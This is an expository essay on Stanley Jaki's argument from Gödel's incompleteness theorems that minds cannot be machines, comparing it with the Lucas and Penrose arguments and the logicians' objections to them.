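# Stanley Jaki's Gödelian argument that minds cannot be machines

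## Jaki's book and the theorems it draws on

Stanley L. Jaki (1924–2009) was a Hungarian-born Benedictine priest and historian of science, with doctorates in theology and physics, who taught at Seton Hall University in New Jersey. In *Brain, Mind and Computers* (1969) he argued that nobody could explain the human mind as a machine, and part of his case drew on two theorems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Roughly, Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms and rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved and cannot prove its own consistency. Philosophers know this kind of argument mostly from a 1961 paper by J. R. Lucas, but Jaki's version focuses instead on proofs of consistency.

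### How the book came about

The book grew out of Jaki's failed attempt to prove God's existence from modern physics and astronomy. In *Brain, Mind and Computers*, a journal paper with the same title as the book, Jaki (1972) recalls that he began looking for a conclusive proof in 1952, as a young professor of theology lecturing on the existence of God. He then lost his voice through a surgical mishap, gave up teaching and entered graduate school. Four years later he had a doctorate in physics but had not found a proof. After two more years of reading in the history and philosophy of physics, at Stanford and Berkeley, he concluded that the method of physics can neither prove nor refute God's existence.

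In *The Relevance of Physics* (1966), a book of more than 600 pages, Jaki used physicists' own words to document the limits of physics. Part of it covers failed hopes of turning other subjects, such as biology and ethics, into branches of physics. He planned another chapter, "Physics and Psychology", but it grew too long for the book. Herder and Herder published it separately in 1969 as *Brain, Mind, and Computers*, at 267 pages. Open Library also lists editions from 1978 and 1989.

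His target was what he called physicalism, the view that the quantitative terms of physics can explain the mind completely. A physicalist, as Jaki saw it, has to make good four claims, and he gave each a chapter:

1. The electronic computer is a physical model on which one can safely build an explanation of mind.
2. The brain works like some known mechanism, preferably a computer.
3. Psychologists can analyse and classify all mental processes in a quantitative framework.
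4. Human reasoning combines atomic concepts, which are themselves faint images of sense perceptions.

Much of his evidence was historical. He argued against the computer as a model of mind by citing people who built or designed computing machines, from Pascal and Leibniz through Charles Babbage to John von Neumann, all of whom, he held, denied that such machines think. Their belief doesn't show that they were right. He stressed that nobody had identified the units in which the brain holds memories, or how it stores and retrieves them. He also pointed to Freud, who drew up a plan in 1895 to reduce psychology to physics and dropped it within a year. Against the idea of atomic concepts, he cited Wittgenstein's unsuccessful search for them and machine translation research, which had taken two decades and millions of dollars and was largely abandoned by 1972.

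The translation example is much weaker now that software routinely translates between the major languages. Jaki (1988) later warned his own side, in *Language, Logic, Logos*, not to base its defence of the mind on what programmers have not yet done, because such gaps tend to close.

The book discusses Gödel only briefly, after all this. In 1988 Jaki referred readers to pages 214–216 for a summary of the debates over the theorems. But in the 1972 paper, he wrote that even if physicalists succeeded in putting the brain, psychology and concepts into numbers, the dualist would still have his "most effective weapon" in Gödel's theorems, because they concern arithmetic, and the realm of quantity is the physicalist's home ground.

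Jaki called his contribution "a negative one", meant to clear the air and deflate physicalism. He did not offer it as a proof of dualism, the view that the mind is not reducible to the body (in his version the two are closely united). In a comment published alongside Jaki's paper, Richard Bube, a materials scientist at Stanford, replied that Jaki wrote as if strict dualism and materialism were the only choices. Bube himself held that the soul is real but emerges from the organisation of the living body. If that view is open, even a complete refutation of physicalism would not establish dualism.

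### The two theorems

Both theorems concern formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of inference so explicit that a machine could check every proof. A proof in a system T is a finite list of sentences, each either an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier sentences. T is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if it proves only true sentences. The standard system for the whole numbers with addition and multiplication is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its main axioms are instances of induction, the principle that if 1 has some property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it.

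The logician Solomon Feferman set out the theorems for a general audience in a centenary lecture, *The nature and significance of Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (Feferman, 2006). The statements here follow his, with small changes of notation.

- First incompleteness theorem: if T is a consistent formal system that includes PA, then there is an arithmetical sentence G(T), the Gödel sentence of T, which is true but which T does not prove.
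- Second incompleteness theorem: if T is a consistent formal system that includes PA, then T does not prove Con(T), the arithmetical sentence expressing that T is consistent.

(Including PA is more than the first theorem needs; much weaker systems will do.)

A good deal of loose talk about Gödel comes from skipping these conditions. If we take every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom, we miss no truths, but no machine can list our axioms, so we don't have a formal system. If we keep addition but drop multiplication, we get Presburger arithmetic, which, as Barrow points out in *Gödel and Physics*, is complete, meaning that it proves or refutes every sentence in its language. And if we give up consistency, ordinary logic lets us derive every sentence, including G(T).

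Gödel's proof starts by turning sentences into numbers. Each symbol of the language gets a number. If "1" gets 1 and "=" gets 2, the sentence "1 = 1" becomes the sequence 1, 2, 1. Using these numbers as exponents on successive primes codes the sentence as 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Since every number factors into primes in only one way, anyone can recover the sentence from 90. A proof is a finite sequence of sentences, so the same method gives each proof a number too.

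Checking a proof is a mechanical matter, and after the coding it becomes a calculation with numbers. "The number n codes a proof in T of the sentence A" is now an arithmetical relation, one that the language of PA can express, and PA can settle each particular case of it. So there is also an arithmetical sentence, written Prov(A), expressing that some number codes a proof of A in T. Gödel then used a diagonal construction to build a sentence G(T) for which PA proves

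G(T) ↔ not-Prov(G(T)).

In other words, G(T) is equivalent to the claim that T does not prove G(T).

Now suppose T did prove it. Some particular number would code that proof, PA could verify as much by calculation, and T, which includes PA, would therefore prove Prov(G(T)). But that sentence is equivalent to the negation of G(T). T would have proved both G(T) and its negation, so T would be inconsistent. Turning this around: if T is consistent, T does not prove G(T). That is just what G(T) expresses, so G(T) is true. (If T is sound as well, it can't prove the negation of G(T) either, since the negation is false.)

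The reasoning shows only that G(T) is true if T is consistent, so anyone who wants to assert G(T) needs some reason to believe that T is consistent.

The second theorem comes from looking at that conditional again. The reasoning behind it is elementary enough for PA to carry out, so PA, and hence T, proves

Con(T) → G(T).

If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G(T) in one more step, and we have just seen that a consistent T never proves G(T). Von Neumann worked this out independently within about two months of hearing Gödel announce the first theorem at Königsberg in September 1930, and wrote to Gödel, who had already proved it.

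Both men saw that the result bore on David Hilbert's programme. Hilbert wanted to secure mathematics by proving formal systems consistent. He planned to do this by reasoning about those systems from outside, in a new subject he named metamathematics, using only methods that avoid the completed infinite. If T already contains all those methods, the second theorem rules out using them to prove T consistent.

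The second incompleteness theorem does not rule out proving T consistent in some other way. Standard set theory, for example, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. *The Relativity of Existence* (2012) quotes the logician Torkel Franzén, who stressed that the theorem is about formal provability and leaves open whether mathematicians can show T consistent by an argument they find conclusive. In Wolchover's *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, the logician Rachael Alvir recalls that Gödel made a similar point in a footnote to his 1931 paper, where he said his unprovable sentences are undecidable only relative to one system.

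### Gödel against a final theory of physics

In *The Relevance of Physics* (pages 127–129) Jaki used Gödel chiefly against the hope of a final physical theory, and he restated the argument decades later in the essay *A Late Awakening to Gödel in Physics*. An advanced physical theory is a mathematical model, and its mathematics includes arithmetic. No system with that much arithmetic contains a proof of its own consistency, so no physical theory can be necessarily true, even in its mathematical part. At a conference in 1976 the physicist Murray Gell-Mann promised a final theory of elementary particles within three years at most, and Jaki told him that Gell-Mann could never be sure that such a theory was final. Jaki later heard that Gell-Mann had told an audience in Chicago that such a theory was impossible to formulate. Jaki disagreed with this too, because he thought physicists might well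 formulate the final theory but could not know rigorously that they had it. He cared about the point for theological reasons, since a Creator would have had nothing to choose if physicists could show that the world has to be as it is.

The usual reply is that physicists are looking for laws and do not need a list of all arithmetical truths. Kreinovich (2008), in *Godel's First Incompleteness Theorem as it possibly relates to Physics*, gives an example. A theory of gravity that predicts where every planet will be at any moment would satisfy physicists, even if it did not settle whether the Moon will keep returning forever to a distance of exactly 250,000 km from the Earth. Barrow likewise sees no reason for incompleteness to obstruct the search for the laws, which is a search for a pattern, perhaps a single symmetry. He expects incompleteness to appear in the consequences of the laws. For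 instance, the mathematicians Francisco Doria and Newton da Costa found that no general procedure can decide whether an equilibrium is stable when enough forces are involved.

These replies work best against the view that a final theory would have to leave out some of the physics. Jaki's claim was about certainty, and I think a different objection to it is stronger.

Jaki grants that, even apart from Gödel's theorems, no theory can guarantee that physicists will never discover something essentially new. That alone prevents anyone from being certain that a theory is final, and a proof of consistency would not help, since a consistent theory can still be false. In *Gödel's undecidability theorems and the search for a theory of everything*, Kiefer (2023) uses a different argument to reach a conclusion close to Jaki's, that physicists can never decide whether a given theory is the final one unless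 space-time is fundamentally discrete.

In *The Relevance of Physics*, Jaki also says that Gödel's theorem reveals the "immense superiority" of the human brain over the most advanced computers, none of which could ever produce an answer to match the theorem in breadth and depth (quoted in Nickel 2009, *In Honor of Stanley L. Jaki (1924-2009)*). By 1972 he was warning readers against a very similar argument.

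### From machines to formal systems

Gödel's theorems are about formal systems, so applying them to machines requires a correspondence between the two. This correspondence holds in both directions.

Given a formal system T, a programmer can write a program that goes through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, checks whether each one codes a proof in T, and prints the last line of every proof it finds. If left running, the program will eventually print each theorem of T, and nothing else.

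Any program that prints sentences of arithmetic yields a formal system, with the printed sentences as axioms and the ordinary rules of logic. A machine has to be able to check proofs in a formal system. It can do so here if each axiom comes with a record of the program's run up to the step that printed it, because the checker can rerun the program that far. If the system is consistent and includes PA, both theorems apply, and the program will never print the system's Gödel sentence or its consistency statement. Logicians make "program" exact by using the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer that follows a fixed program with unlimited time and memory.

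The theorems bear on mechanism, the thesis that the human mind is a machine or that some machine could match its output. They imply that if some machine printed exactly the arithmetical sentences that people can prove, and those sentences were consistent and included PA, then there would be a true sentence of arithmetic that no person could ever prove.

The correspondence between machines and formal systems covers only the sentences a machine prints. Consistency, in Gödel's sense, is a property of those sentences, and running correctly does not guarantee it. For example, a computer can follow its program without fault and still print both a statement and its negation, if those are its instructions.

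## Jaki's argument from proofs of consistency

Jaki started from the second theorem and asked where a proof of consistency could come from. He gave the argument in two paragraphs of the 1972 paper and a few lines of the 1988 essay, and the five steps below come from those two texts. (A short blog post on the 1969 book, *Jaki's Comments on Human Consciousness and Computers* (2012), attributes a more familiar argument to it, that a person can always construct a Gödel sentence to defeat a given machine.)

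1. Counting and calculating make sense only if they follow consistent laws.
2. Those laws need a proof of consistency. Without one, Jaki wrote, 2 and 2 "will not always and necessarily make 4".
3. By the second theorem, the proof has to use assumptions from outside the laws. Those assumptions need a proof in their turn, and so on without end.
4. Steps outside the laws are metamathematical. By definition they have no "quantitative symbolization", so nobody can build them into a computer as machine parts.
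5. A machine therefore cannot "go outside itself", as Jaki put it in 1988, to get the proof of consistency it needs. A mind can.

He concluded that the explanation of man by machines "completely breaks down". Neither text states the second half of step 5 outright, but the argument doesn't work without it. If minds had the same limitation, the theorem would give no reason to think they differ from machines.

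### Whether arithmetic needs a proof

In step 1 Jaki seems to mean "consistent" in the everyday sense of always getting the same answer. In step 3 the word has Gödel's sense, and a machine can work regularly without being consistent in that sense. People have calculated very successfully on inconsistent foundations. Krajewski (1988), in *Did Gödel Prove that We Are Not Machines?*, gives the example of the infinitesimal calculus, which mathematicians developed that way for centuries while avoiding the contradictions. He adds that the shortest proof of a contradiction might be too long to matter in practice, much as large programs run for years with bugs in parts that nobody uses. Still, everyone would prefer consistent axioms, so we can grant step 1.

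Step 2 is harder to accept. PA is consistent exactly when no chain of inferences leads from its axioms to 0 = 1, whether or not anyone has proved that there is none. In 1988 Jaki wrote that a machine without a proof of its consistency would not work in a "genuinely machine-like manner". But Pascal's adding machine gave correct sums in the 1640s, almost three centuries before anybody had a consistency proof for arithmetic, and its wheels would have turned the same way if no such proof existed.

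A machine would also gain little from proving its own consistency. Suppose the second theorem were false and PA did prove Con(PA). An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the one expressing its own consistency, so this proof would not help anyone tell whether PA was consistent. A consistency proof is useful only if it rests on something we trust independently of the system, whether a person or a machine gives the proof.

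Maybe Jaki was concerned with knowledge, and stressed "necessarily" because we aren't entitled to be certain that arithmetic will never go wrong until we have a proof. This is a better premise, and it fits what he told Gell-Mann about final theories. But together with step 3 it implies that people never reach certainty either, because every proof rests on assumptions that require another proof. Jaki did not believe that. In the 1988 essay he says that we are immediately certain of ordinary external reality, that this certainty is "never achieved with the aid of mathematics", and that it alone assures us that mathematics applies to the world. Someone who holds this view does not need step 2.

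### What an outside proof looks like

Step 3 is mostly right. In 1972 Jaki limited the theorem to a "sufficiently broad" set of laws. His 1988 version, that no set of mathematical propositions can contain its own consistency proof, is too strong. Willard (2018), in *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert’s Consistency Program*, reviews 25 years of work on weak systems that prove their own consistency. These systems avoid the theorem by dropping assumptions such as that any two numbers have a product. They are poorly suited to ordinary arithmetic, so they hardly help a defender of mechanism, but they show that Jaki's 1972 qualification is needed.

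Krajewski sounds close to Jaki's claim that the regress never ends. He writes that we have to postulate the consistency of a strong theory "as an act of faith", because a proof of it requires a stronger theory. But a stronger theory isn't strictly required. The classic counterexample is Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 consistency proof for PA.

Gentzen's proof uses ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The ordinal ω comes after all the counting numbers, followed by ω + 1 and, much later, ω² and ω^ω. The limit of the sequence ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), and so on is called ε₀. In outline, Gentzen attached an ordinal below ε₀ to every proof in PA, then gave a mechanical procedure that would turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. If PA proved 0 = 1, repeating the procedure would produce an endless decreasing sequence of ordinals. No such sequence exists, so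 PA doesn't prove 0 = 1.

Nearly all of this is elementary reasoning that PA can carry out. The exception is the principle that no such sequence below ε₀ descends forever. PA can prove this up to any particular ordinal below ε₀, but not for all of them at once.

A weak fragment of arithmetic together with Gentzen's principle proves Con(PA). Yet this system isn't simply stronger than PA, because it lacks many instances of induction and so fails to prove some things that PA proves. Someone who doubts unrestricted induction but finds the principle about ordinals evident can therefore learn from Gentzen's proof that PA is consistent. Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, describes a programme of such results, in which logicians reduce the consistency of one system to that of another. They make progress whenever there are better reasons to accept the second system than the first.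 Jaki is right that nobody will prove consistency from no assumptions, but a person can reasonably stop at assumptions that seem evident, as people do in every other subject.

### Why metamathematics fits into a machine

The clearest mistake in the argument is step 4. Gödel's coding turns claims about proofs into claims about numbers. Feferman writes Con(F) as the statement that no number y codes a proof in F of 0 = 1, which is a metamathematical claim with a quantitative symbolization. Without such a symbolization, there would be no arithmetical sentence for the second theorem to show unprovable. Jaki therefore cannot keep both step 3 and step 4, because the theorem he uses in step 3 depends on the method that refutes step 4.

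Metamathematical reasoning can also be formalized, and the proof of the second theorem depends on formalizing some of it in PA. In Gentzen's proof, each ordinal below ε₀ has a finite name, and a program can tell from two names which ordinal is smaller. If the one extra principle is added as an axiom, a computer can check the whole argument line by line.

The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson did this for Gödel's own theorems. In 2013 he completed proofs of both in Isabelle, a program that accepts a step only if it follows by fixed logical rules. He worked with a theory of finite sets that is equivalent in strength to PA. Natarajan Shankar had already done the same for the first theorem in 1986. Paulson planned the proofs and the program checked them, so this is no evidence that Isabelle could have discovered incompleteness. But it does show that there is something here for a machine to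 work on, which Jaki denied in step 4.

A consistent machine whose output includes PA never prints its own consistency statement. But it doesn't follow that there is a sentence, or a kind of step, that no machine can produce, which is what Jaki needs. A machine that lists the theorems of PA never prints Con(PA), but a second machine with Con(PA) as an extra axiom does.

### A program that keeps stepping outside

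Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, uses almost the same image as Jaki when he writes of people "standing outside the system" and seeing that an unprovable formula is true. If stepping outside a system means adding its consistency statement, it is easy to write a program that does so, and a single machine could do the second machine's work as well.

Let T₀ be PA. Let T₁ be PA with Con(PA) as a new axiom, let T₂ be T₁ with Con(T₁) as a new axiom, and so on. A program can generate this sequence, because writing down a system's consistency statement is routine once we have a description of its axioms. Each system after T₀ proves the consistency of the one before it. If PA is sound, then Con(PA) is true, so T₁ has only true axioms. Con(T₁) is therefore true as well, and the same reasoning applies to every later system.

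Let T* be the system containing all these axioms. It includes PA, and a program can list its axioms, so Gödel's theorems apply to it. T* is consistent because its axioms are all true. By the second theorem, it does not prove Con(T*).

T* cannot prove its own consistency, even though it proves Con(T₀), Con(T₁), Con(T₂) and every later statement of this form. It proves each of these statements from a separate axiom, but it doesn't prove the single sentence that for every n, Tₙ is consistent. That sentence is equivalent to Con(T*), because any proof of a contradiction in T* would use only finitely many axioms and would therefore already be a proof in some Tₙ.

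Jaki's regress is therefore real, and the program never reaches the end of it, because after we add Con(T*) there is always another consistency statement to add. But the program took infinitely many steps of the sort that step 4 rules out, and each took it outside its previous system. Krajewski makes the same observation about Gödel sentences. A single computable function takes any machine on a complete list and gives a sentence that, if the machine is consistent, is true but not provable by that machine. A defender of Jaki can correctly reply that this function is also computed by a machine, which has its own Gödel sentence, but this leaves open whether the defender is a machine too.

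The systems in the sequence from PA stay consistent because PA is sound. But adding consistency statements by rote can make a consistent system inconsistent, as Feferman shows with a system F that consists of PA and the negation of Con(PA). F is consistent because PA does not prove Con(PA), so Con(F) is true. If we add Con(F) to F, the enlarged system proves Con(PA), because F includes PA and so F's consistency implies PA's. But the enlarged system also has the negation of Con(PA) as an axiom, so it is inconsistent.

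Taking the next step safely therefore requires knowing more than that the present system is consistent. It is enough to know that the system is 1-consistent, which means that whenever it proves that some number passes a mechanical test, some number does. Šikić notes in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* that this is more than is necessary. But it indicates that a mind "going outside" would need some grasp of whether the system's theorems are true.

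In 1939 Alan Turing studied how far such sequences can go, continuing them past T* through further infinite stages. Feferman reports the surprising result that, for any true statement that every number passes a given mechanical test, some such sequence proves it at an early stage.

The proof depends on how one describes the sequence. Suppose the program tests 1, 2, 3 and so on, and adds the usual consistency statements while the numbers pass. If a number fails, the program adds the consistency statement of the whole collection it is building. The collection would then contain its own consistency statement, and by the second theorem it would be inconsistent. So the next system, which takes the collection's consistency as an axiom, proves that no number ever fails.

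But we can trust this proof only if we already know that the program never finds a number that fails, which is what we wanted to prove. If some number did fail, the same recipe would give an inconsistent system, and that system would prove the sentence too.

In 1962 Feferman extended this work by showing that Turing's sequences miss some truths of a slightly more complicated form, where for every number there is another that stands in some checkable relation to it. He also showed that one can reach every truth of arithmetic by adding, at each stage, a stronger principle than consistency, which says roughly that if the system proves something of each number in turn, then it holds of all numbers. Feferman agrees with Penrose that nobody can lay down in advance a mechanical procedure that carries out these extensions once and for all. This would help Jaki only if people could reliably find the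 right sequences, and neither Turing nor Feferman showed that they can.

There is some reason to doubt it. Suppose a person did prove, by ordinary mathematical means, that their own mathematical reasoning is consistent. Krajewski points out that a machine with the relevant part of that person's abilities could reproduce the proof, and would then have proved its own consistency, which by the second theorem no consistent machine can do. (The philosopher Hilary Putnam's objection to the better-known versions of the argument is closely related.)

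Krajewski shows that no program has a general ability to recognise which machines are consistent. Given any machine M, we can build another that runs M without printing anything and prints 0 = 1 if M ever stops. The second machine is consistent only if M runs for ever, and Turing proved that no program can tell this in every case. People would surpass every machine if they had the general ability, but assuming that they have it assumes the conclusion.

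### Knowing arithmetic by understanding numbers

The best repair is to drop the requirement of a proof from step 2. On this view, people know that arithmetic is consistent because they understand what numbers are. They see that the axioms of PA are true of the numbers and that the rules of logic lead from truths only to truths. So everything PA proves is true, and since 0 = 1 is false, PA does not prove it. This avoids the regress because understanding, unlike a formal proof, does not require a consistency proof for some further system.

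I think this is a good reason to believe that PA is consistent, and probably the one most mathematicians would give. Feferman, discussing Penrose's use of the same idea, has two reservations. The first is that there are other ways to establish consistency besides appealing to truth, such as results like Gentzen's. The second is that the appeal to an intended meaning becomes less secure as systems get stronger. Gödel said in a 1933 lecture that the axioms of set theory, read as meaningful statements, presuppose a Platonism "which cannot satisfy any critical mind". These reservations do little to weaken the argument for whole numbers, where Feferman allows that questions of truth may well have determinate answers.

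A machine can also produce this reasoning, which is a problem for Jaki. PA cannot define truth for its own sentences, but we can add a predicate for "true", with axioms that specify how the truth of a complex sentence depends on its parts, and allow induction for sentences that use the predicate. The enlarged system proves that every theorem of PA is true, and hence that PA is consistent. A program can print this proof, so to separate the mathematician from the program, Jaki has to say that the mathematician sees why the axioms are true while the program only manipulates symbols.

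This is a further premise about minds and machines. He believed it, and he may be right, but the second theorem concerns what follows from which axioms, so it gives the premise no support. In *Satan stultified*, Lucas (2003) concedes the general point about his own argument, calling "entirely valid" the philosopher Paul Benacerraf's objection that no purely mathematical argument can settle the matter. Feferman accepts something very like the missing premise, that understanding is essential to mathematical thought and machines cannot share it, but writes that Penrose's Gödelian argument does nothing to strengthen his conviction.

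## The arguments of Lucas and Penrose, and how Jaki's compares

Jaki asked who can prove that a machine is consistent. Lucas and, later, the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose asked who can see that its Gödel sentence is true. These questions are closely related because, as Feferman notes, Peano arithmetic proves that a theory's Gödel sentence is equivalent to the statement that the theory is consistent. Much of the criticism logicians have made of Lucas and Penrose therefore applies to Jaki too.

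### Lucas's game with the mechanist

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, presents his argument as a game. A mechanist first offers a definite machine as a model of Lucas's mind. The machine corresponds to a formal system T, and Lucas constructs its Gödel sentence, G(T). If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it will never produce G(T). But Lucas can follow Gödel's proof and see that G(T) is true, so the machine does not match his mind. The mechanist may try again with a machine that has G(T) as an extra axiom, but that machine has a new Gödel sentence, which Lucas uses in the same way.

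Adding a random element to the machine doesn't help the mechanist, because T still contains everything the machine could print, as long as it picks only among valid steps.

Turing had already objected in 1950 that this beats only one machine at a time, and that nobody could beat all machines at once. Lucas replied that he didn't need to, because a model of his mind has to be one particular machine. He argued that he only has to show one difference between his mind and each machine proposed, even if the machine is better at everything else.

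### Who vouches for consistency

Hilary Putnam objected that Gödel's proof shows only that G(T) is true if T is consistent, and T can prove this conditional too. To establish something the machine can't prove, Lucas must also know that T is consistent.

In *The Gödelian Argument*, a talk he gave in 1996, Lucas (2003) answers that the mechanist must vouch for the machine's consistency. He compares the game to Oxford's two public examinations. If the mechanist refuses, the machine fails the first, because a machine that might affirm anything is not a plausible model of a mind. If the mechanist agrees, the machine fails the second, because we then know that its Gödel sentence is true and that the machine cannot print it.

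But this makes Lucas's knowledge depend on the mechanist's assurance that T is consistent. If the mechanist is wrong, G(T) is false and Lucas was wrong to assert it. If the mechanist is right, Lucas has received information that the machine did not have. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that a system can without contradiction learn from an outside source that it is consistent. Given the same assurance, the machine can derive G(T) as easily as Lucas did. Lucas would say that it is now a different machine, but by that standard he is also no longer the Lucas whom the first machine was supposed to match.

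Lucas also suggests asking the mechanist whether the machine can print its own Gödel sentence. If it can, it is inconsistent, and if it can't, it is consistent, since an inconsistent machine could print every sentence. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, replies that a mechanist who correctly answers "no" must already know that the machine is consistent. A program could also ask the question and draw the same conclusions from the answer.

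Establishing that a system is consistent can be as hard as any problem in mathematics. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Koellner (2018) considers Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis added as an axiom. This system is consistent exactly when the hypothesis is true. When he wrote, nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true, so nobody could see that the system's Gödel sentence was true, even by reasoning outside the system.

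Lucas also held that minds can use informal arguments for consistency, which nobody can completely formalize. Raatikainen argues in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments* that a mechanist can accept such arguments if they are less certain than mathematical proof. If they are as certain as proof, Lucas is claiming that people have absolutely certain proofs that cannot be formalized. That claim is stronger than the one he set out to establish, and Gödel's theorems do not support it.

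### Human inconsistency

Putnam also suggested that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its Gödel sentence, so Lucas could never find a sentence that such a machine cannot prove. Lucas answered that people contradict themselves by mistake, not as a policy. They withdraw a contradiction when they notice it, and they are not prepared to say just anything. He considered a machine with a stop-rule that rejects the longer proof whenever the machine has proved both a statement and its negation. He thought this a poor model of a mind, because it is irrational to accept a form of argument only when its conclusion is convenient.

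This shows that people try to be consistent, but their principles could still hide a contradiction, as Gottlob Frege's system of logic did until Bertrand Russell found it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* cites a plain error, Alfred Kempe's faulty proof of the four-colour theorem, which stood from 1879 to 1890. Krajewski himself finds it very implausible that human thought is hopelessly inconsistent, and we can grant Lucas the point. But Putnam's first objection remains, because people could be consistent without being able to prove it.

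Lucas thought that a fallible machine that corrects itself would still be subject to Gödel's theorem, but that depends on how it corrects itself. A program could accept every statement of the form "all numbers pass this mechanical test", try the numbers one by one, and withdraw a statement as soon as a number fails. The statements it never withdraws are exactly the true ones. They include the Gödel sentence G(T) of every consistent system T, since G(T) amounts to the claim that no number codes a proof of G(T) in T. No machine can list exactly these statements, so they are not the theorems of any formal system, and Gödel's theorem does not apply to them.

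The program doesn't prove any Gödel sentence, because no one can tell at any stage which of its accepted statements it will later retract. But fallible mathematicians are in a similar position when they revise their beliefs, and Putnam made the general point in 1995 that Gödel's theorem does not cover programs that can retract statements they have accepted.

### Machines that nobody can identify

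Benacerraf argued in 1967 that a person may be a machine without being able to find out which one. To construct G(T), we need a description of T, and the program of a human mind might be too complicated for any human to understand.

Lucas replied that the mechanist has to justify the claim. If Lucas is a machine, he must be a particular one, and it must be possible in principle to know which. When Lucas first presented the paper, in Oxford in 1959, the philosopher Michael Dummett had pointed out that other mathematicians could help him with the complexity. Lucas later added that computers could too.

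Even with help with the printout, they would still have to establish that the program is consistent. Mechanism also does not require anyone to produce the printout. Raatikainen distinguishes the claim that human mathematics matches one specified formal system from the claim that it matches some formal system or other. Lucas's game tests only claims of the first kind. Lucas concluded that mechanism is false because the mechanist can never win, but a mechanist who can't name the right machine may still be right that there is one.

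Krajewski illustrates this with a robot called Luke, the product of many generations of robot evolution on the Moon, whose mathematical abilities equal Lucas's. Nobody designed Luke or understands his program. Lucas could not prove that Luke is consistent or that their abilities are equal. Luke could also use Lucas's argument to conclude that he is better than any human mind.

### Answering every machine

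David Lewis granted in 1969 that no machine can produce all the sentences that Lucas's argument would entitle him to assert, but objected that there is no reason to think Lucas can produce them all either. Lucas answered that he needs only one of them for each machine. That is correct, but he must still be able to find the right one for any given machine.

The statistician I. J. Good pressed this difficulty. If the mechanist keeps adding Gödel sentences, the game soon goes past all the finite stages, as Turing's sequences do, and the players need names for larger and larger infinite ordinals. No program can name all the ordinals they need. Lucas agreed, but said that people use ingenuity to invent new names when the standard ones run out. He was confident that they can always do this, but he gave no proof, and a mechanist can equally expect every person to get stuck at some point.

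Krajewski proves that any fixed method of playing the game ends in contradiction. Suppose Lucas has a procedure, one that a computer could carry out, that takes a machine's program and returns a sentence, which the machine doesn't print if it is consistent. The sentence need not be a Gödel sentence, or even true. Since a computer could carry out the procedure, some machine M prints exactly the sentences that the procedure ever returns. If those sentences were consistent, M would be consistent, so the procedure would return a sentence for M that M doesn't print. But M prints every sentence the procedure returns, so those sentences must be inconsistent.

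(The 2020 paper restates a result whose general conditions Krajewski published in 1988 and 1993. Bowie had shown in 1982 that Lucas's own procedure leads to inconsistency.)

Lucas could avoid the contradiction by answering only machines he knows to be consistent, but then there may be consistent machines he cannot answer, and one of them may match his mind. Or he could say that he improvises and has no fixed procedure. He describes the argument this way in his 1996 talk, calling it a schema that has to be adapted to each case. Krajewski objects that this reply assumes the mind has powers no program has, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

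### Gödel's either/or

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion in a lecture on 26 December 1951, first published in 1995. His argument assumes that people, under ideal conditions, can prove only truths. If a machine matched them in arithmetic, the statement that the machine is consistent would be true, but no person could ever prove it. So either no machine matches the human mind in arithmetic, or there are arithmetical problems that no human could ever solve, or both. The unsolvable problems would be Diophantine, meaning that they concern the whole-number solutions of polynomial equations.

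Gödel believed the first alternative was true and the second false, but he didn't claim to have proved this. He thought each alternative was "very decidedly opposed to materialist philosophy". If no machine matches the mind, then the mind cannot be reduced to the brain, which he took to be a finite machine. And if there are mathematical truths we can never know, then mathematics can't simply be our own creation, since a creator would know everything about what he had made. Jaki would have welcomed the first conclusion, but it depends on the premise about the brain as well as the theorem.

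Koellner makes the reasoning precise with a formal system that has axioms for arithmetic, for truth, and for what an ideal human mind can prove. He is generous to Lucas. The ideal mind knows every logical truth and draws every consequence of what it knows. It proves only truths, and when it can prove something, it can also prove that it can. From these axioms one can derive Gödel's either/or. The logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson settled what happens if we add a version of mechanism:

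- Reinhardt showed that we can consistently add that some machine prints exactly the arithmetical sentences the ideal mind can prove.
- Carlson showed that we can consistently add that the ideal mind can prove that there is such a machine.
- Reinhardt showed that we cannot consistently add that there is a particular machine of which the ideal mind can prove this.

So even an ideal mind might know that it is a machine, as long as it can't know which one. This means that nobody can refute mechanism from these axioms alone, though it doesn't make mechanism true. Koellner finds no further assumption in Lucas or in Penrose's early work that would make a refutation possible.

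### Penrose's first argument

Penrose took up the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He used a version of the first theorem, based on Turing's work, that concerns whether computations ever stop.

Suppose all programs are numbered C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, and let A be a procedure for finding out that a program runs for ever. A is sound in the sense that, when given the numbers q and n, it stops only if C_q runs for ever on input n. Running A with the same number given twice is a computation on a single number, so some program C_k carries it out. On input k, C_k does just what A does with k and k. If A stopped when given k and k, C_k would stop on input k too. But A is sound, so it stops in that case only if C_k runs for ever on input k. So A doesn't stop, and C_k runs for ever on input k. Anyone who knows that A is sound can work this out, although A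 fails to establish it.

Penrose concluded in 1994 that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true. Chalmers accepts this conclusion, which is essentially what Gödel had said. But mathematicians might still be using a sound algorithm that they can't recognise as sound. Penrose thought this very implausible. He argued that such an algorithm would be reducible to axioms and rules, and that mathematicians could surely see that each of these was correct, since otherwise they would be relying on something dubious.

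Chalmers replies that the algorithm might be a simulation of a whole brain, which would not look like axioms and rules. A theorem of logic guarantees that some system of axioms and rules has the same output as the simulation, but its rules might be as complicated as the brain. Mathematicians can check the familiar principles of arithmetic, but it doesn't follow that they could check this system.

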